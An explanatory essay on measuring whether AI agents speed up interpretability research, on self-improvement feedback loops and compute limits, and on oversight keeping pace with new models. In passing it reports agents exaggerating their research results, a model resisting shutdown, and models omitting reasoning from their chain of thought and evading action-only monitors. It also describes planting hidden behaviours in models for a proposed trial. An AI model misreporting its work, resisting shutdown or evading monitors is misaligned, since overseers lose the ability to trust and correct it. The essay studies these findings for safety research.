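METR's early trial is the main reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own speedup. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had known for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task (the design is quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The misjudgement is more likely than the slowdown to have persisted, because people who use AI on a task still cannot observe how long it would have taken without it.

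METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, ten developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

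METR considers the later estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the total falls from 80 hours to 72, and the measured saving is 10%.

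Some developers also did unrelated work while an agent was running, and could not say how long the task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

With its trial in difficulty, METR turned to other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and is confident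 that both overestimated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

*METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task (2026)* gave every participant the same task, which removes the problem of people choosing what to submit. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that further trains a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot, and everyone had AI, so it measured the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not over working without AI.

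None of these trials measured how quickly people come to understand a model. The developers were writing software, and the people in the pilot were making a program run faster.

### What would show that understanding has sped up

METR has tried to measure progress in the capabilities of AI models by results instead of effort. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, to see whether the models were improving faster than before. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.

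METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed the evidence.

To measure whether understanding of AI systems is advancing faster, researchers would need something to count. A company could keep a dated list of questions about its models, such as why a model misreports the results of its own tests, and write down in advance what an answer to each would have to predict. It could then count the questions whose answers predicted those things correctly, and keep testing those answers.

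Raw counts would still need adjusting for the number of researchers and for answers that turn out to be wrong. Suppose 10 researchers settle 20 questions in one year, and 20 researchers settle 60 in a later year. The count has tripled, but each researcher settles only 1.5 times as many. If 2 of the early answers and 15 of the later ones turn out to be wrong, 18 and 45 correct answers remain, which is only 1.25 times as many per researcher.

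The later questions might also be easier. To guard against this, researchers could set aside a sealed collection of models with unexplained behaviours and each year give a few of the models to people who had not seen them, along with the current tools. If the typical time to a correct explanation fell from 60 hours to 20, people would be explaining that kind of behaviour three times as fast. The cause might be agents, better interpretability methods or more computing power. A randomised trial can separate the effect of the agents from the rest.

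### A trial with hidden behaviours

In such a trial, one group of researchers would train 12 models to have a hidden behaviour and give four others similar extra training without a hidden behaviour. One model might, for example, recommend riskier investments whenever the user mentions a deadline. The behaviours should be new, so that no agent has read about them. The training should also include plenty of ordinary text, to hide the traces of narrow training.

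Sixteen teams of two interpretability researchers would then investigate four models each, for up to 40 hours per model. Each team would use agents on two of its models, chosen at random, and work without them on the other two. Each model would go to four teams, two with agents and two without, so that neither a strong team nor an easy model could bias the result. When working without agents, teams would keep their usual software, interpretability tools and computing budget, but could not have language models write code or interpret results for them.

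METR's difficulties suggest that the organisers should pay well, draw the assignments before the teams know anything about the models, and count every investigation a team starts, including those it abandons. Teams would also need time to practise with the agents beforehand, or the trial would partly measure how quickly people learn a new tool.

**What counts as a correct explanation.** Each team would submit an explanation of at most 300 words, covering what the model does, when, and what the behaviour depends on. Readers who have never seen the model, and don't know which teams had agents, would use the explanation to predict the model's responses to 200 new prompts. Some prompts would be ordinary, and others would test the limits of the explanation, for instance by conveying urgency without a deadline or mentioning a deadline in Portuguese. A second group of readers would make the same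 predictions from the prompts alone.

An explanation could pass if it removed at least 80% of the errors made by people who saw only the prompts. If they got 80 of the 200 wrong, people with the explanation could get no more than 16 wrong. The test has a word limit and human readers because an agent might otherwise submit a long technical account that predicts well but that nobody can use.

The team could still make good predictions from a mere description of the behaviour, so it would also have to name one change to the network that should stop the behaviour and a similar change that should not. The organisers would make both changes, then check whether each one stopped the behaviour and whether the model still behaved normally on other prompts.

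Each team could submit three times per model. It would learn only whether it had passed, and would face new prompts each time. With unlimited attempts, a team using agents could submit guesses until one succeeded.

The main result would be the hours people work before an explanation passes, including the time they spend checking what their agents produced. The organisers would record the elapsed time separately, since an agent can run overnight. They would also need to count the hours spent on failed investigations, because averaging only the successful ones can make agents look more helpful than they are. Suppose that six out of ten investigations with agents succeed, after 10 hours on average, and that nine out of ten without agents succeed, after 20 hours on average. The average successful investigation takes half as long with agents. But if every failure uses up the full 40 hours, both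 groups have worked 220 hours, and the teams with agents have found only two thirds as many correct explanations.

**How large it has to be.** Some behaviours will take far longer to explain than others, which makes small differences hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group is r times as fast as the other, a simple trial needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / (ln r)²

investigations in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. With σ = 0.8, meaning that times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.2, detecting a doubling takes about 21 investigations per group. The twelve models with hidden behaviours would provide 24. Detecting a speed-up of 1.3 would take about 150, so a trial of this size could miss a modest but useful gain. It would require up to 5,120 hours of work, which at $150 an hour comes to $768,000, before the cost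 of agents and chips.

The organisers could learn three other things with little extra work. If teams with agents claimed to explain a behaviour in one of the four models that had nothing hidden more often than teams without them, the agents would be making false findings more convincing. Running the agents alone on all 16 models would show how much the people contribute. And if the teams estimated how much time the agents had saved them, before seeing the results, the organisers could check whether researchers still misjudge their own speed as the developers did in 2025.

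Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to explain than ones that arise by accident. A second round could use unintended behaviours that nobody can yet explain, because the scoring relies on predictions and interventions and doesn't require knowing what was planted. The organisers would still choose the questions. To find out whether agents also help people choose better questions, the organisers would have to let teams set their own for several months and have independent experts judge which answers were worth having. This would be much slower and more subjective.

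## Whether better understanding feeds back into AI progress

A trial with hidden behaviours could show that agents help people understand AI models faster, but not that this understanding helps developers build better models. AI could improve quickly while people's understanding of it barely grows, or better understanding could be one cause of the improvement.

*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea that AI could improve itself to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. His argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the new design is better.

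### Two loops

In the trial-and-error loop, AI agents try many changes to a training method and keep the ones that raise a score, without anyone needing to know why they worked. The resulting model is better at trying further changes. In the understanding loop, AI helps researchers learn how models work, developers use the findings to build better models, and those models help researchers learn more.

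Suppose a developer wants a model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. An agent could train 150 small models on different mixtures of data and keep the best mixture. Or researchers could find the part of the network where the sums go wrong and change the training to repair it. Both methods might lead to the same score. But if the developer then trained a larger model, the mixture would need testing again, while a good explanation of the mistakes would let researchers predict whether the repair still works.

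Trial and error suits the way developers build AI today. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a model to predict a very large body of data. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI companies want recipes that work and have little interest in theory for its own sake. Mathematicians are disappointed by a proof that nobody can follow, because they want proofs partly for the ideas in them, but a training recipe still produces a better model even if nobody can explain it.

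Someone has to choose the measure that agents are scored on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that agents can't game. Patel replies that developers already have good measures, above all how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That measure covers the first stage of training, but it does not help much with aims such as honesty. For those aims, a developer who understands the model could choose a better measure.

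The understanding loop depends on four premises:

1. AI speeds up the study of AI.
2. The findings improve AI systems.
3. Each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next.
4. No other input, such as computing power, limits the pace.

If only the first two are true, understanding contributes to AI progress, but the loop slows with each cycle. The trial-and-error loop also needs the last two to be true, and most of the evidence about them comes from that loop.

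Agents already do much of the routine work in the study of AI, so the first premise is plausible, but nobody has measured how much they help people who are trying to explain a model. The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is not a substitute, because it measures what the models can do rather than how well anyone understands them.

### Findings that changed how developers build models

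The field's best-known early case concerns induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later reaches "Mary" again, an induction head attends to what followed the first "Mary" and copies "Smith". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads may account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

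Fu, Dao and colleagues used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to improve state-space models, which process long texts with less computation than attention-based models but were worse at predicting language. They based a test on what induction heads do. A special token appears in a sequence, and when it appears again, the model has to output whatever followed it the first time. An existing state-space model answered correctly only about a third of the time. The researchers then designed a new layer that answered correctly every time and also closed most of the gap with attention on ordinary text. The designers of Mamba, a later and better-known state-space model, also used a version of the test.

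These researchers learned from interpretability what the rival design lacked, but it is harder to say how much time this saved. They also used a second test, which involved recalling pairs of items and came from older work on memory in neural networks, so they might have found the weakness anyway. Once they had a test, they could improve the design by trial and error.

More recent work uses interpretability in training itself. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect when Google's Gemma 3 was probably making something up. They then used the probes' readings as the reward in reinforcement learning. The trained model, running alongside the probes, was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original, and its scores on standard benchmarks held up. The model still improves mostly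 by trial and error, but interpretability supplies a score that developers had no easy way to get. The risk is that a model could learn to make false claims without activating the probes, and its developer would then lose a way of catching them.

The agents that corrected ten failures in small models nearly completed the loop. To make a model resist jailbreaks, they edited a pattern of activity that human researchers had already linked to refusals, so AI used a finding about AI to improve an AI system. But the loop is complete only if the improved model helps researchers learn more, and refusing more harmful requests doesn't make a model better at research.

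Better understanding of AI systems might speed up AI research by making models more honest. Owen and Bye found that agents' reports made their research look better than it was, so people had to check everything. Suppose researchers spend half their time on such checks, and someone who understands why models exaggerate finds a way to train them not to. If that halves the checking time, each study takes three quarters as long and researchers complete a third more of them, even if the new model is no cleverer than the old one. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is a more direct way for interpretability to speed up research than helping to design a new architecture.

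The case for a large effect through architecture is weak. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than architecture did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Research on induction heads informed architecture, which seems to have mattered less than data, though the balance may differ at AI companies, which keep their datasets private.

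Understanding may contribute more by helping developers predict which methods will still work in a different model. In *Import AI 454*, Clark highlights Anthropic's warning that its automated researchers tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given.

Developers could measure how much understanding contributes to AI progress by giving two groups of agents the same model to improve and the same chips. Only one group would have interpretability tools and everything researchers know about how the model works. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment could not isolate the effect of understanding, because the agents shared their findings.

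### The worry that interpretability speeds up capabilities

Many people go into interpretability to make AI safer. If the second premise is true, their findings could also speed up the arrival of systems they are not ready for. For example, Anthropic published its induction-head work openly, and other researchers used it to build a competitor to the standard design. Anyone can use published findings like these, including developers with no interest in safety.

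In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a rule to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They concluded that no rule can identify exactly which work does this, because the boundary is too fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. Their rule could exempt narrow safety work, though they suggest dropping that exemption if it proves hard to judge which work qualifies.

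They also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on computing power, but it would exempt most of the interpretability research that could matter for design. A researcher can study induction heads in a very small model, and the computing power an experiment uses is a poor guide to what other people will do with the result.

So far, the risk that better understanding will speed up AI progress looks modest. Interpretability has informed a few designs and training methods, while companies find improvements by trial and error all the time. Publishing the findings also lets outsiders check them and use them to detect faults. The balance of risks and benefits could change if agents start producing many findings relevant to design. It already varies with the kind of work, since a method for detecting deception helps a competitor less than an account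 of what an architecture cannot do.

### When each gain outweighs the next difficulty

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. A feedback loop therefore speeds up only if better AI raises the pace of research by more than the remaining problems grow in difficulty. A simple model makes this precise. Let I be all the research done so far and A the capability of AI, with

A = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling the amount of research doubles capability if r is 1, and less than doubles it if r is less than 1. Suppose AI does the research at a rate equal to A.

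To double A, the total I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. But AI is now twice as capable, so it does research twice as fast, and

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times the last

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8, it takes 1.19 times as long. Small differences in r build up over ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand. If the first takes six months:

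| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | The tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 29 months | 12.3 years |

When r is above 1, capability in the model becomes infinite in a finite time, about four and a half years for r = 1.2. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the model is useful for judging whether AI progress speeds up, but not where it stops.

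To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have become more efficient with how fast companies have increased their research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual formula:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If inputs double in a year and algorithms become 2.3 times as efficient, r is about 1.2.

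In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this question. In a companion study the same year, he and Houlden estimated how many times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, using a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last and progress soon fizzles out, while at the top each takes only 0.6 times as long and progress explodes. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI had found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Their estimates for other kinds of software, such as image recognition, were above 1 but had wide margins of error.

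Such estimates may be too high, because some new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain depends on the larger run. When the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips.

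Davidson guesses that companies measure efficiency often enough to keep this bias small. But it could still move an estimate from slightly above 1 to below 1. A gain of 2.5 times implies a growth rate about 24% lower than a gain of 3.3 times does, and cutting an estimate of 1.2 by 24% brings it to 0.9. Davidson asks companies to publish both figures, which would show how large the correction is.

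All these estimates concern research on algorithms in general, most of which is trial and error. Nobody has estimated r for the understanding loop, which would require knowing how much better models become each time researchers double what they know about them. The understanding loop could also lose speed if research speeds up less than AI capability does. Suppose a doubling of capability makes the research 2^a times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. If people still check the findings, a doubling of capability might make interpretability research only 1.6 times as fast (a ≈ 0.7). Even with r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.1 times as long as the last. The understanding loop could therefore slow down while the trial-and-error loop speeds up.

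### Computing power as a bottleneck

Agents can propose thousands of experiments, but they need chips to run them. The dispute over a "software-only" intelligence explosion is about whether this limit matters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, defines such an explosion as a feedback loop that runs on a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. In this loop, better AI systems use the pool more efficiently to advance AI research, and the process continues through many factors of ten before it dies out.

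Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much faster algorithms must improve to speed up AI progress by a given amount when progress also depends on chips. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs each used to supply half of AI progress. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to advance 2.5 times as fast.

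Researchers need both labour and computing power to find those algorithms. If the two are equally important, and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Making algorithms advance two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that keeping progress at double its old rate would take perhaps ten times the labour that people would supply alone. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it relies on the square-root relationship, which assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips.

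Economists use a more general formula that drops this assumption:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the worse labour is at replacing computing power. The table shows how much effort rises when labour grows and computing power does not:

| How well labour replaces computing | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (ρ near 0, the square root) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
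| Less well (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| Badly (ρ = −2) | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's experience rules out the most severe view (the bottom row of the table). Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress, mostly through extra labour from AI, without running into a shortage of computing power. This evidence does little to distinguish the other two rows, which are similar at ten times the labour but differ greatly at a hundred times. Davidson therefore says that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and has always considered this the most plausible version of the objection.

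Older data do not settle the question. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted formulas of this kind to a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, labour could replace computing power quite easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter, the two had to grow together. The result depended on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, which is also the issue behind Davidson's concern about scale-dependent algorithms.

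*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), contains evidence for both sides. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. This makes a software-only loop more credible, since large gains evidently do not require ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover the algorithms. Critics of Anthropic's earlier report on self-improvement raised the same point, including Matthew Barnett of the company Mechanize, who said that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way.

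Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) writes that METR's investigation at Anthropic found no bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns so far. This is evidence for the third and fourth premises as they apply to trial and error, over about a year. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

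The understanding loop needs a different mix of inputs. Many interpretability experiments use an existing model, so they take far less computing power than training a new one, and a chip shortage should slow them less. They take more human attention, because people have to check the explanations and decide which ones to act on. A finding also can't help the next round of research until a developer has trained a model that uses it, which can take months. More chips would shorten the training, but people would still have limited time to check explanations.

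### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

The most striking recent evidence on either loop is OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen code, which Pachocki published in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The measure, log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began producing a run of new results in mathematics at around 0.76. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

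*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training runs grow, would suggest a slowdown.

If AI contributed to the improvement, this could be an example of the trial-and-error loop. Huxiu reports that OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027. But agents, human ideas or a larger budget could all produce the same falling loss curve, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

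gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no loop. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the product of two years of research coming together. If the company fixed its problems then, it could apply two years of human ideas at once, use computing power it had not been able to exploit, and train a few successively larger models over the following months. The curve would bend sharply without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it.

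The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The acceleration therefore looks larger than it would have after steady progress. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas. If AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling at least as quickly without a matching increase in computing power.

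Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, newer models would look worse than they are. That might explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026.

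Pretraining loss doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful, including everything it later learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open reasoning models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall (range 35% to 75%). A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

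None of this directly shows whether better understanding feeds back into AI progress. OpenAI could reach a lower loss by trying ten thousand recipes or by working out why one of them should succeed, and the loss alone wouldn't show which it had done. To find out, the company could record, for each change to its training, whether anyone had explained in advance why and how much it would help. If the explained changes held up better in larger models than the unexplained ones, understanding would be contributing something that trial and error does not.

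### Other causes of faster progress

The doubling of progress at Anthropic is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI, because METR examined the causes as well as the result. Its chart still allows a milder interpretation. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped once with the larger Mythos model and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. By Cotra's method, if algorithms and training runs each supplied half of earlier progress, progressing 1.63 times as fast requires about five times the labour, while progressing twice as fast requires about nine times. Both interpretations include some acceleration, but they imply quite different strengths for the feedback loop.

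AI progress has also sped up at a time when AI could do little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This new way of training models made progress easier for a while, and Davidson thinks the same thing explains some of the recent speed-up. A single good idea can therefore nearly double the pace without any feedback, so a doubling is convincing evidence of a loop only if researchers can rule out such causes or the pace keeps rising.

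Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10–20% and gives 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an explosion above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo expects many limitations of current systems, such as how much data they need, to disappear once automated research speeds up. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies that much confidence in the feedback loop.

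They disagree about trial and error on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil's definition of the loop requires AI systems to become better at AI research, whether or not anyone can explain how. A developer could therefore accept all of Kokotajlo's forecast and still have no reason to expect interpretability to advance at the same pace.

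## Whether understanding can keep pace with capability

People could learn more about AI systems every year and still understand less about the ones they use. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs answers about that model, and answers about its predecessor may no longer apply. Geologists can take an extra ten years to explain a rock formation and find it unchanged, but if an interpretability team needs an extra year, the company may have replaced the model by then. For safety, then, the speed of research matters mainly relative to the pace of new releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that as AI takes over more of AI development, progress could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

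### How the lag grows

Suppose researchers need 24 months to explain one generation of a company's models well enough to answer the main safety questions about it, and the company releases a new generation every 12 months. The researchers finish explaining the first generation 24 months after its release. The second is already 12 months old when they start on it and 36 months old when they finish. The third is 48 months old when they finish, so the lag grows by 12 months with each generation.

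If AI makes explaining s times as fast and releases c times as frequent, then

growth in lag per generation = 24/s − 12/c

| Explaining becomes | New generation every | Time to explain one | Lag grows per generation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 times as fast | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 times as fast | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 4 times as fast | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |

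Suppose a company releases one generation of models a year, and researchers can explain half a generation in that time. The backlog of unexplained models grows by half a generation each year. If AI doubles both rates, the company releases two generations a year and researchers explain one, so the backlog grows by a whole generation each year. To keep up, researchers would have to speed up their work twice as much as the company speeds up its releases.

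A fourfold speed-up is enough to keep pace only if each generation of AI systems is as easy to explain as the last. If each takes 20% more work than the one before, explaining the fifth takes more than 12 months, and the researchers finish it nearly 15 months behind. To keep up, they would have to double their speed every four generations.

The numbers are invented, and the model treats understanding as a single job that is either finished or not. In practice, an automated audit for known faults can take days, while working out why an AI system deceives people could take years. A company may therefore keep up on some questions and fall further behind on others.

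### What carries over to the next model

Researchers can reuse some of what they learned about earlier models. If a quarter of their findings about the last generation still hold, explaining the new one at three times the old speed takes 6 months instead of 8, which matches a six-month release cycle. But they still have to check those findings on the new model. If checking takes a tenth as long as redoing the work, explaining a generation takes 6.2 months, and the lag grows by about six days with each release.

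Methods carry over well from one model to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same procedure to translate activations into sentences for three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and with each model the explanations became more informative as training went on. But their translator consists of two altered copies of the model under study, one to turn activations into text and one to turn the text back into activations. Each new model therefore needs a new translator, and somebody has to test its output.

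General patterns can also carry over between models. Cammarata trained versions of the old image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them understandable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. Cammarata reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of weights. If this holds, researchers should be able to describe most neurons in the next model before seeing it.

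The descriptions are less durable. A network trained from scratch is unlikely to represent "Colorado" in the same neuron as its predecessor did, so agents have to write the descriptions again. More of the old descriptions may still apply when a company makes a new model by training an existing one further. Shone and Dunlap found that such training mostly reused neurons that already had a recognisable function.

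Outsiders also have to guess how far their findings apply to the most capable models. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether methods tested on open models work on unpublished architectures. The post's author expects at least some of these methods to work, perhaps until companies adopt fully recurrent designs, which repeatedly feed their internal state back into themselves.

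An explanation of a model's behaviour can be out of date by the time it is published. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user mentions a harmful purpose. On 129 questions with two options each, such a remark lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. The researchers found that a feature linked to refusal helped turn attention heads away from the right option, and suppressing that feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. This is a good explanation, but the model was already a year old, and Anthropic had released its successor, Haiku 4.5. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention on Haiku 4.5 to learn whether the newer model works the same way.

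Findings about what models cannot do are especially likely to become outdated. OpenAI once tested how well several leading models could control their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. The models did surprisingly badly. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't control its written reasoning may also be unable to hide its plans from a monitor. More recent models are better at controlling their chain of thought.

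### Reasoning that models no longer write out

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The chain of thought is often the evidence that takes the least effort to examine. For example, by reading Gemini's reasoning and then testing a clearer prompt, Google DeepMind's researchers worked out why it had resisted shutdown. Without this written reasoning, they would have had to run many more behavioural tests or look inside the network. In the model of the lag, each question that people can no longer answer by reading the chain of thought adds to the 24 months.

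AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examines how this evidence might disappear, drawing on the literature and interviews with 25 experts. It concludes that current methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about the most drastic of these, a switch to designs that reason entirely in their internal state and write no readable text. AISI also warned that people might not notice some of these losses, because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties involved.

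AISI has since tracked some of them in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. They are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when instructed to, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

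These results show what models can do when instructed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Even recent models struggle to keep leaving things out over tens of thousands of words, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

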